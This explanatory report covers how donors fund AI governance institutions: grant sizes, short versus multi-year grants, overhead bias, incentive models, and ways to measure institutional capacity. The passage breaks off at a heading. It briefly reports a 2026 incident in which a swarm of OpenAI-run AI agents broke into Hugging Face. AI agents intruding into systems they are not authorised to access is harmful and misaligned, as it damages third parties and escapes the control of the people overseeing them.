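# How donors judge long-term investment in AI governance institutions

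## AI governance institutions and the donors who fund them

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, public bodies, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. Legislatures, regulators and AI companies do much of this work. Nonprofit institutions do a good part of the rest: think tanks, university centres, training programmes, advocacy groups, and third-party laboratories that test AI systems. These institutions sell little, and many depend on grants from foundations and wealthy individuals. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

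### What the institutions do

Policy think tanks work out what a rule on AI would require, which agency could enforce it and how companies might get round it. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, an account of Coefficient's strategy, Berger and Oehlsen say they value several kinds of research, including studies of possible international institutions and frameworks for regulating the riskiest models. They also value concrete proposals, such as California's SB 53, that make large developers adopt certain safety and security practices.

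Advice to governments and companies brings such research to decision-makers. One result is the "if-then" safety policy, in which a company commits in advance to apply a stated safeguard if tests show that a model has a given dangerous ability. Berger and Oehlsen credit the format to a group that includes several AI companies, a British government department, a think tank (the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

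Training programmes run fellowships that prepare newcomers for jobs in nonprofits, government offices and AI companies. Advocacy groups press for particular rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology, for example, lobbies American legislators and regulators on civil rights in digital life. Independent testers check what AI systems can do, including whether a model could help with a cyberattack or with dangerous biological research. They also help investigate accidents. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in two main outside organisations to analyse the breach, and that one was Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that Coefficient helped to start and still funds.

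Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of testing capacity "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Governments move more slowly than the technology, in Berger's view, and the public AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have struggled to keep staff. Companies could pay, but few people want them to regulate themselves. Berger is not neutral, since he runs the biggest funder in the field, but there is a reasonably good case for his argument apart from his word. A good safety rule benefits everyone a little, so no single customer has much reason to buy the research behind it, and the customers with the most money are the companies the rule would bind.

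Some funders try to keep AI governance work independent of corporate money. The Astralis Foundation, a British fund that pools money from more than a dozen donors, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. The European AI & Society Fund, a pool of mostly European foundations, says in *Reclaiming AI for people, society and planet* that it aims to find money for its field that is free of corporate ties. Governments and companies do fund some related work. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a pool of more than £27 million for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), to which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all contribute. But companies can fund this research far more comfortably than they can fund campaigns to regulate them.

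### Outputs, outcomes and kinds of grant

Donors and evaluators use the word "output" for something that a funded organisation produces and can count, such as a report, a briefing or a trained fellow. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, takes around 100 people in each cohort, and each person who finishes counts as one output.

An outcome is a change in what others do. European law now restricts social scoring and biometric surveillance, and the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* lists defending these restrictions among the achievements of the fund's grantees. The grantees campaigned for them, but so did many other people, and politicians cast the votes. Outcomes are therefore much harder than outputs to credit to one organisation.

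Institutional capacity is the skilled staff, knowledge, relationships, reputation, procedures and reserves that let an organisation keep doing useful work. For example, OpenAI could call on Redwood in the Hugging Face investigation because Redwood already employed people who had spent years studying how AI systems misbehave. Recruiting and training such a team in the weeks after the breach would have been hard.

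Donors give two main kinds of grant. A project grant pays only for a named piece of work. In 2026, the European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offered up to €150,000 to organisations that would develop and test ways of talking to the public about AI's effects on data centres, jobs and young people's lives. General support lets the organisation spend the money as it judges best. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million.

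The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, illustrates it with a researcher called Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing the same question as Alice, they may well find her results anyway, and then a grant to her has achieved much less than her publications suggest. The paper also discusses a real grant that is still disputed, the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. Critics hold that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere a little sooner, and that the donor gained some influence over its approach to safety. The two sides agree on what the grant paid for but disagree about what would have happened without it, and there is no record that could settle the question.

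### How the funding began

The earliest organisations in this field were tiny and focused mainly on extreme risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. According to Campos and Schiff, a small group of private donors sustained the field. Larger sums arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute.

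Open Philanthropy entered the field in the same year. Its money came mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In 2016 its staff saw at least a 10% chance that by 2036 there would be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They were much less sure how to respond. In a 2020 post quoted by Berger and Oehlsen, Luke Muehlhauser, who directs the governance programme, asked whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by letting states with lower safety standards take the lead. Given this uncertainty, the programme funded academic research, new institutions to study policy, and training for people who might staff them. It gave grantees wide freedom and funded groups that disagreed with one another.

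Some of those grants were small. Berger recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the first grant to the student project that grew into MATS, made in 2019, was $250,000. But Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's total for the field at $330 million by 2023. By then the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had led legislatures to take up AI, and funders that had concentrated on technical research moved a larger share of their money into policy.

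### What the totals include

Funding has grown steeply since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

These sums cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" (the last means recruiting and training people for the field). The label doesn't mention governance, and Coefficient Giving doesn't say whether its policy grants are part of the total or in a separate budget, so the $1 billion can't be treated as a budget for AI governance. There may be some overlap, since one of its example grants, $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, came partly on the recommendation of Muehlhauser, the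 governance director. But the largest single grant, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, pays for alignment research. Coefficient puts its technical safety grants at $157 million for 2025. If the $351 million was counted on the same basis, $194 million was left that year for security, fieldbuilding and any policy work the total includes.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund updated in November, uses a different scope and puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million. This total combines two funds in Coefficient's public database, $324.3 million from one for transformative AI and $85.0 million from one for global catastrophic risks. Its compilers warn that the database omits some very large grants, including Resolution's. The table below lists the eight donors in the bulletin with the highest expected giving for 2026. All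 the amounts are for AI safety broadly, including governance.

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Post by a Coefficient programme director |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | Manifund's estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
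| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit of a plan for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Plan in an August job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations of its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |

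With the five smaller funders that Manifund lists, the columns total roughly $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, but this somewhat overstates the growth in independent sources of money. Moskovitz, whose fortune backs Coefficient, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round and is one of the funders of Lightcone Commons. An institute with grants from all three could still depend heavily on him.

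### Donors outside effective altruism

Several donors in the table have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to direct gifts where they do the most good. Its members became interested in AI because they feared it could cause a catastrophe. Older foundations have mostly come to AI through concerns about democracy, civil rights and work. Manifund omits most of these older foundations.

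Their biggest venture is Humanity AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists ten founding partners, including the Ford and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and MacArthur itself. The commitment averages $100 million a year over five years and covers democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A grant to protect artists' copyright would count towards the total, as would a grant to a policy institute.

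The pooled part of the money is much smaller so far. In May 2026, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reported $8 million for twelve organisations and another $10 million for an open call. Ten of the twelve received $500,000 each, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the AI Now Institute, whose grant is for policy research on accountability. Humanity AI got its first executive director only in July, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026).

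Some of the partners also fund AI work separately. The Packard Foundation's *Democracy, Rights, and Governance Initiative Overview* (2026) includes research, policy and safeguards on AI in a programme for American democracy, so the AI work is hard to separate from the rest. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), which is not a founding partner of Humanity AI, aims to give $100 million through 2031 to universities, think tanks and other independent institutions. That sum covers biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI.

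European sums are smaller still. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million across 27 countries since 2020, less than Coefficient's single grant to BlueDot. The fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* describes a recent set of renewed awards, which total €1.8 million and average about €129,000 per organisation. The fund renewed them on the ground that civil society needs long-term, flexible money to sustain its capacity.

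### New fortunes and too few grantmakers

All of these amounts may soon seem small. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend close to $40 billion annually, which Berger told Smith was like four or five Gates Foundations.

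Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of stock.

How much of this will reach AI governance, and when, is anyone's guess. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press, whose report KSL carried, that few technology executives have actually managed to "empty the safe", and global health and animal welfare charities are hoping for the same money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will have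 an outsized influence on the gifts, and notes that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one of the movement's conferences. Thirty people is not many in a company that had 5,300 staff by the time it listed. The founders' own ties to the movement, which the article also documents, are better evidence, since they hold so much of the stock. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.)

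Institutions that exist partly to monitor AI companies may come to depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with those companies' shares. To keep financial interests out of its policy funding, Coefficient by default donates its stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation. Moskovitz and Tuna also moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025. A policy institute that takes a gift directly from a founder has no such safeguard unless it sets one up.

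Donors have too few grantmakers to give their money away. A grantmaker has to find an organisation, study its plans and judge its staff, and may also have to recruit a founder if the organisation is new. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its growth. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on teams focused on AI, or about $23 million each if they commit $1 billion this year. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people for its AI resilience programme. Coefficient has responded by shortening its investigations and requiring fewer signatures. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

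The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses fewer permanent staff. Twelve part-time recommenders produced its 2026 main round of 115 grants, so the staff shortage depends partly on how a funder organises the work. The chief executive of the company that runs the process has acknowledged that it has led to confusion and delayed decisions, and that some recommended applications never went through.

### The example institute

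A donor choosing between forms of grant faces all this on a smaller scale, and an example makes the choice easier to follow. The example institute works on AI policy and has 12 staff and a budget of $3 million a year. It writes reports, briefs officials and trains a few fellows. The institute and every figure about it are invented.

A hypothetical donor has $10 million to give a hypothetical institute, at $2 million a year for five years. The donor can make five one-year project grants, each for a named piece of work, such as a study of testing rules in the first year and a fellowship programme in the second. Each grant requires a new proposal and a new decision. Alternatively, the donor can make one five-year general support grant, which requires only one decision and lets the institute's director choose how to spend the money. The two options differ in how long the donor commits and how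 freely the institute can spend. A real donor could separate these, for instance with a five-year grant for a single project.

The sum is large for an institute of this size. In this invented example, each staff member costs $250,000 a year including overheads, so $2 million covers eight of the twelve for a year. How much the donor achieves depends first on whether the institute would otherwise have gone without those eight people or another funder would have paid for them.

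## Why donors favour visible short-term results

The donor with $10 million for the example institute would probably find the five project grants easier to approve, because each produces something the donor can point to within a year. The five-year grant pays for a director's judgement and the skills of eight people, and it is hard to tell after a year whether those have improved. Psychologists, economists and people who study foundations have offered explanations for why donors favour results they can see soon, some supported by good evidence and others closer to guesswork.

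### What is easy to judge

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a music dictionary. Some saw only an undamaged dictionary with 10,000 entries, and others saw only one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. The smaller book got higher offers, but people who saw both books offered more for the larger one. A torn cover is easy to judge without a comparison, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have.

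Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, found the same reversal with charities. They asked 94 Americans how much of a hypothetical $500 they would give. One charity spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The other spent $50 on administration and saved two lives. The table gives the average gifts.

| Charity | Gift when seen alone | Gift when seen side by side |
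|---|---|---|
| 60% overhead, five lives saved | $156 | $310 |
| 5% overhead, two lives saved | $254 | $102 |

Caviola and his co-authors call this the evaluability bias, a tendency to weigh a feature by how easy it is to judge. In a second study, with 201 people, they varied the overhead of a charity that always saved five lives. People who saw it alone gave $284 when overhead was 5%, $192 at 30% and $117 at 90%. A charity with 5% overhead that saved only two lives got $316, so saving three fewer lives made no detectable difference to donations. When people saw the two charities side by side, they always gave more to the one that saved five lives, but the gap shrank as its overhead rose. People seem to dislike overhead somewhat for its own sake, or for what they think it implies.

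Part of the problem is that people can judge a percentage against 100%. In another of the studies, a charity that "saved two lives" received $287, but the same charity received $224 when people read that it saved two of every ten at risk.

The main result has held up fairly well. Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated the first study with British subjects and found the same reversal for charities that save people. However, the gap between charities seen alone (£79 versus £65) was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test. The effect was weaker for animal charities.

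The gifts in these experiments were small, mostly hypothetical, and made by members of the public. Foundation staff compare applicants all year, which should help protect them from this bias. But comparison worked in the experiments because the researchers printed the number of lives saved next to each charity, and nobody can do that for an AI policy institute. A grantmaker can compare two institutes' papers, briefings and overhead, but has to estimate the rest. Some use scoring rubrics, whose value is disputed. So I expect the bias to be weaker among professional donors than among the public, but not absent.

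Donors also seem to avoid overhead because they want their own money to reach the cause. In *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*, Gneezy (2014) asked 449 Californian students which of two real charities should receive $100, then carried out one student's choice. When a clean-water charity had no overhead, 73% chose it, but only 49% did when its overhead was 50%. Another group was told that the overhead was 50% but that someone else had already paid it, and 71% of them chose the charity. If the students had avoided overhead because they saw it as a sign of waste, it should have put off this group as well.

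In a larger test, an education foundation sent 40,000 letters, in four versions, to people who had given to similar causes. Three versions mentioned a $10,000 gift from a private donor, and each described its use differently.

| What the letter said about the $10,000 | Share who gave | Total raised |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of it | 3.4% | $8,040 |
| It was seed money for the project | 4.8% | $13,220 |
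| It would match other people's gifts | 4.4% | $12,210 |
| It covered all the overhead | 8.6% | $23,120 |

A charity has to pay its overhead either way, so its accounts come out the same whether it uses the gift as seed money or to cover overhead. This suggests that a donor who pays for the example institute's rent and accountant could make it easier for the director to raise project money from other donors. It is unclear whether foundations would react the same way as people who receive appeals by post.

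### How rewards for papers can crowd out training

Donors' preference for countable results does harm mainly by changing how institutes spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of why this happens. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests didn't measure.

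In the model, a "principal" (here the donor) pays an "agent" (here the institute's staff) who has two tasks. The agent puts effort t₁ and t₂ into them. The principal sees only a noisy measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and pays a fixed sum β plus a reward at rates α₁ and α₂:

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

The best contract makes the joint gain of both sides as large as possible. With independent measurement errors, that gain is

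B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

B is the benefit to the principal and C is the cost of the effort to the agent. The last term is the cost of giving a cautious agent pay that depends partly on luck. It grows with the agent's dislike of risk, r, and the size of the measurement errors, σ₁² and σ₂².

If nobody can measure the second task, the variance of its measurement error (σ₂²) is infinite and the reward rate for it (α₂) has to be zero. The agent finds an hour of work equally burdensome on either task, so any positive reward for the first task draws all effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it between tasks as the principal asks. So if both tasks matter enough, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no reward for performance, even when the principal can measure the first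 task well.

All figures for the example institute are invented. Its 12 staff have 480 working weeks a year to divide between papers and training. A paper takes 20 weeks. The donor can count papers and fellows but can't see how much the fellows and junior staff have learned. In this example, the value of each activity is the square root of the weeks spent on it, so each extra week adds a little less than the one before.

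| Weeks on papers | Weeks on training | Papers | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 240 | 12 | 31.0 |
| 360 | 120 | 18 | 29.9 |
| 480 | 0 | 24 | 21.9 |

With a fixed grant, the staff can split their time evenly, which gives the highest value, 31.0. If renewal depends on the number of papers, the staff in the model spend all their time on papers (the bottom row), and the institute publishes twice as much but is worth 29% less. The model also allows for rewards making people work harder, but to get back to 31.0 with papers alone, the staff would need 960 weeks, or 80 weeks per person per year.

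The middle row is probably more realistic, since staff who care about teaching will keep doing some of it. In that row, the number of papers rises by half and the value falls by only 3%. A donor therefore does little damage by asking for a few reports, but much more by making renewal depend almost entirely on publications.

The result also depends on how the institute trains people. If fellows learn mostly by drafting papers with senior staff, more papers may mean more training, and rewarding papers then makes more sense in the general version of the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A donor could avoid the problem in the same way, by paying two researchers against an agreed list of papers and funding the teaching staff without targets.

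One version of the model is especially close to the case of institutional capacity, because the unmeasured task is caring for a productive asset, such as a machine that a worker on piece rates runs too hard. The evidence for this version comes from business. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no incentive pay, while franchisees, who gain or lose with the restaurant's long-term value, kept at least 90% of sales. Charities may differ because their staff often accept lower pay to do work they believe in.

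### Calendars, careers and credit

Other explanations concern how foundations operate. Hannah Smith (2026) wrote *From Belief to Practice* for Exponent Philanthropy, an American association of foundations with few staff. She blames annual budgets, yearly grant dockets and boards that worry about committing money for years ahead when the economy is uncertain. The Luther I. Replogle Foundation tried multi-year grants in 2007 but pulled back when the economy weakened. Years later it resumed them, giving three-year grants to a few partners it already trusted.

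Some AI funders also take months to decide. According to Manifund, applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September. The fund makes faster grants between rounds, but an institute that relies on the main round waits five months to learn what it can afford.

Boards may get too much blame for short, restricted grants. *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020), a Center for Effective Philanthropy study, surveyed 168 chief executives and 105 programme officers of American foundations. The responses did not support claims the researchers had heard that boards stop staff from making longer, less restricted grants, or that programme officers prefer short, restricted ones. Only six chief executives gave the board as a reason for not making multi-year general support grants.

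Staff turnover may plausibly favour short-term results, because a programme officer who expects to leave in three years gains little from a result in year eight, but the evidence is indirect. When Buteau and colleagues asked programme officers how they choose grantees for multi-year general support, the most common answer, from 31%, was the foundation's relationship with the grantee. A foundation can lose much of that relationship when the officer leaves. Tenure varies at Coefficient Giving, the largest AI funder. It says three senior staff, including Luke Muehlhauser, have worked on AI and biosecurity for many years, but the person who leads its grantmaking in both areas had held the job for only 18 months in September 2026.

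A donor who funds a project can take credit for a specific result, such as a report or a fellowship, while a donor who gives general support contributes to all of an institute's work but can't claim any one result as their own. The students in Gneezy's study wanted their own $100 to do the good, and people who give millions probably sometimes feel the same. In the survey by Buteau and colleagues, 29% of nonprofit leaders attributed the shortage of long, flexible grants to mistrust and a wish to keep control, though they were guessing at their funders' motives.

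### The starvation cycle

Donors' dislike of overhead can reinforce itself, as "The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle" (Goggins Gregory and Howard, 2009) describes. Donors expect low overhead, so charities spend too little on it and report even less than they spend. Donors see the low figures and conclude that good charities need little overhead, so the next charity to apply has to match them. Over time, charities run short of trained staff, working computers, financial controls and reserves.

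Buteau and colleagues found that 56% of the foundations that make project grants sometimes or always limit the share that can go on overhead, with a median limit of 15%. They cite research by the consultancy Bridgespan that found overhead of between 21% and 89% at high-performing nonprofits. About 82% of the foundations with a limit set it below 20%, which is below that whole range.

Suppose the example institute gets $2 million a year in project grants with a 15% limit on overhead, and its true overhead on that work is 30% (both figures are invented). The grants cover $300,000 of the $600,000 overhead, so the director has to find the other $300,000 each year. She can ask other donors, put off repairs and training, or relabel some of the overhead as research. Relabelling keeps the cycle going, because the next donor will see an institute that apparently manages on 15%.

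High overhead is not a sign of quality either. Caviola and colleagues cite studies that found no correlation between overhead and cost-effectiveness. In parts of the AI field, the pressure to keep spending low has now reversed. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for staff.

### Good reasons for a short grant

A one-year grant is a fairly cheap way for a donor to learn whether the director of an institute it has never worked with hires well and finishes projects. In its second attempt, the Replogle Foundation took this approach and gave long grants only to organisations it already knew.

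Short grants also leave the donor free to stop, which matters more the more likely the donor is to do so. Chief executives in the Buteau survey most often rated multi-year grants as equal to or better than single-year ones, except for the foundation's flexibility to respond to new opportunities. Donors to AI work sometimes change their minds. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of public statements by the recipient, who had already received money from an earlier, faster grant.

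Some donors also worry that long grants lead to complacency. One foundation leader told Buteau and colleagues that the word "multiyear" makes trustees picture the foundation as a cash machine with no standards. Smith replies that a long grant can still require annual updates and a review of its assumptions. That is true, but a director can more easily ignore an update when no money depends on it.

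Doubt about policy is a more serious reason to avoid long-term funding in AI governance than in most fields. Muehlhauser's doubt about the effects of tighter regulation is a good reason not to pay for five years of campaigning for one rule. It is a weaker reason to avoid five years of general support, because a director with unrestricted money can drop a policy that starts to look harmful, while a project grant for that policy gives her a reason to continue.

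Finally, some grants are short because the work is short. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth just over $1 million. One gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force that tested how well AI models manipulate people. The European Union's AI Office needed the results before it gained enforcement powers on 2 August, so a five-year grant would have made no sense. But only a group that can assemble a capable team quickly can take on a six-month project, so short grants often draw on capacity that someone else has paid for. Another of the five grants gave $301,600 to the Berlin nonprofit Future Matters to support standing groups that coordinate about 130 organisations. Future Matters took over two of these groups from organisations that could not sustain them.

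### How rare long, flexible grants are

In the ten years before the Covid pandemic, 57% of the grants in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's records were multi-year, 21% were general support, and only 12.4% were both. Advocates of flexible funding often quote the last figure, which sounds like evidence that donors avoid long commitments.

The other two figures point somewhere else. If foundations had decided on length and on freedom quite separately, 57% of the 21% would have been multi-year, which is 12% of all grants and almost exactly what happened. About 59% of the general support grants were multi-year, against 56% of the restricted ones. American foundations were holding back freedom more than time. (The bar for time was low, since the study counts anything of two years or more as multi-year.)

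Buteau and colleagues expected to find an obstacle that explained the shortage of multi-year general support, but they did not. Among chief executives, 63% favoured giving it to more grantees, but only 17% of those whose foundations already gave some expected to give more the following year. Of 109 chief executives whose foundations gave such grants or were about to start, 21 had met any barrier. Most of those whose foundations gave none had never considered it, because it did not fit their approach. One said, "Our resources are for conducting the work." Ten leaders of community foundations had a more practical reason: they controlled too little money. Only 28% of the chief executives invited to the survey answered it, and they may well be more interested in the subject than those who did not.

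Practice has shifted since then, though the size of the shift depends on the measure. GEO, a membership body that campaigns for such grants, reports in *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025) that 87% of American grantmakers give some multi-year funding, up from 79% in 2017. The median share of grant budgets that goes to general support rose from 20% to 38%. The 87% is less impressive than it looks, because a single two-year grant is enough for a foundation to be counted. In Exponent Philanthropy's 2026 data, which Smith reports, 80% of foundations made single-year general support grants and 32% made multi-year ones. The multi-year grants averaged nearly $68,000 over three years, and the single-year grants about $51,000. If the $68,000 is the total, a grantee that moved from an average single-year grant to an average multi-year one would get more certainty but less than half as much money each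 year.

### Grant lengths in AI governance

It is hard to accuse Coefficient Giving, the biggest donor in AI, of short-termism based on the length of its grants alone. The table compares some of its grants with two that the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from around the world.

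| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | BlueDot Impact | $25.6M | 3 years | $8.5M |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $68M | 3 years | $22.7M |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | over $70M | 2 years | over $35M |
| Packard Foundation | International Dialogues (2025) | $300,000 | 12 months | $300,000 |
| Packard Foundation | International Dialogues (2026) | $150,000 | 12 months | $150,000 |

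The Epoch grant is a renewal, worth more than double what Coefficient gave the group over the previous four years. If it runs to term, Coefficient will have funded Epoch for about seven years. Coefficient expects that transformative AI may arrive soon, but it shows this urgency mainly by deciding quickly. It also argues that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years because they need time to hire and plan, which is a reason to build capacity early.

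However, Coefficient chose to publicise these grants, and none of the three recipients is a conventional policy think tank. An institute like the invented one can't assume it would get the same terms.

Packard's grants fit the complaint better. The second was for core support, which gave the organisers more freedom, but it was half the size of the first and also lasted a year. Packard has no general rule against longer grants, though. Packard Foundation's *Center for Effective Philanthropy Inc* shows 24 months of general support for that organisation, at the same $100,000 a year as its previous 12-month grant.

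The criticism that donors favour short-term results is strongest in Europe. For *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), the European AI & Society Fund asked its grantees what they needed, and their main priority was core funding over several years. Some said they had to offer staff short-term contracts that were close to precarious. Many expected to cut back their AI work sharply, or stop it, without a further grant. Two thirds also had money from at least one of the foundations behind the fund, and grantees relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate for core funding. Several were worried because some of these foundations were reviewing their strategies. The survey was voluntary and is now more than three years old, and grantees have an interest in asking for longer grants. But short-term contracts are a concrete problem, because a director with twelve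 months of funding can't safely promise anyone a job for longer than that, and an experienced policy researcher with other offers may not take it.

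## Measuring an institution's capacity and its part in policy change

If the donor gives the example institute $2 million a year for five years, the institute may get better at its work, and laws or company policies may change partly because of what it does. Either can happen without the other. The legislature may not take up a strong institute's subject in those five years, or a minister may happen to need a paper that a weak institute has just published. A donor who looks only at laws will therefore often reward luck, and looking only at staff and reserves could mean funding a well-run institute that nobody listens to. It makes sense to keep separate records of what the institute has become able to do and what it has helped to change.

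### Staff and knowledge

Most of a small institute's capacity depends on what a few people know, so the simplest indicator is how many senior staff leave each year. A director can make this figure look better by keeping people who do poor work or by describing those who leave as junior. The donor can prevent the second by agreeing on a list of senior posts with the director at the start.

Departures of junior staff are harder to interpret. In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt point out that some organisations train young advocates who then move to more prominent employers. The field benefits from these moves even though the organisation loses staff. A record of where departing staff go is therefore more useful than a turnover rate.

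An institution has depth if someone else can do a senior person's job when that person is away. Donors can measure this by counting the core jobs with a deputy who has done the job for at least two weeks in the past year. This is better than counting every job with a named deputy, because a director can quickly name deputies who have never done the job.

Knowledge is harder to measure, because the obvious method, counting papers, measures output rather than knowledge. One option is to have an outside specialist assess three papers a year for errors and usefulness. The donor should select the papers at random and choose the specialist, because the institute will look better than it is if it chooses either.

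The figures that institutes publish about themselves can be hard to interpret. Applications for the Centre for the Governance of AI's three-month fellowships rose from 670 to 9,700 in a year, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). This increase mostly reflects how many people wanted to work on AI policy. The centre also surveyed its former fellows, who estimated on average that the programme had moved their careers forward by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. Few people can know what their career would have been like otherwise, and former fellows have reason to judge the programme generously. With 9,700 applicants for 36 places, the centre is unusually well placed to get better evidence by comparing the fellows' careers with those of applicants who only just missed a place.

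### Access, reputation, procedures and speed

Meetings with officials are easy to count, but staff can easily inflate the total. A better measure is how often officials make contact first, for instance when a committee lawyer asks the institute to check a clause. Staff can inflate this figure too, by prompting a friendly official to send an email or by logging one enquiry as three. If the log has names and dates, the donor can call a few of the officials to verify the entries.

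Reputation across parties matters because an institute that only one party trusts loses most of its influence when that party loses power. The donor can pay someone to interview ten legislative aides from each party in confidence and record the result from the less friendly party. The institute shouldn't supply the aides' names. A similar method has worked on a larger scale. *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact* (Taylor, 2022) describes how the Think Tank Initiative, a ten-year programme of flexible grants to think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America, surveyed senior policy figures about the evidence they needed.

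Other institutes' opinions are also useful, but Teles and Schmitt warn that rivals for the same grants may be too harsh and friends too generous. They still think people in a policy field usually know fairly well which of their peers do good work. Those people may not share their opinions with a consultant they don't know.

A handbook doesn't show that staff can carry out its procedures. To test this, the donor can ask for a yearly drill in which a person who has never done a task, such as correcting a published error or handling a conflict of interest, does it from the written instructions. Staff can rehearse for the drill, but rehearsing gives them practice with the procedures, which is most of what the donor wants.

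Speed of response is the median number of days between an official's question and a checked answer. An institution can improve its figure by answering carelessly or by leaving hard questions out of the log. To catch careless answers, the specialist who grades the papers can also grade a few of the answers.

Each of these indicators becomes less reliable once funding depends on it, for the reasons in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The Ford Foundation has tried to keep indicators and funding apart. In 2016 it launched BUILD, a programme of five-year flexible grants that also pays for institutional strengthening. *How to assess the impact of core support grants?*, from the Trust, Accountability and Inclusion Collaborative, describes how Ford's office in Indonesia asks these grantees less about projects and beneficiaries than about improvements in the organisation, such as its financial resilience.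 Grantees assess themselves with a questionnaire, the Organizational Mapping Tool, and Ford is not very strict about how they report progress, except on finances, which probably makes their answers franker. But a grantee still has reason to describe many weaknesses when asking for help and few when asking for renewal, so it can appear to improve without changing.

### Reserves and the survival ratio

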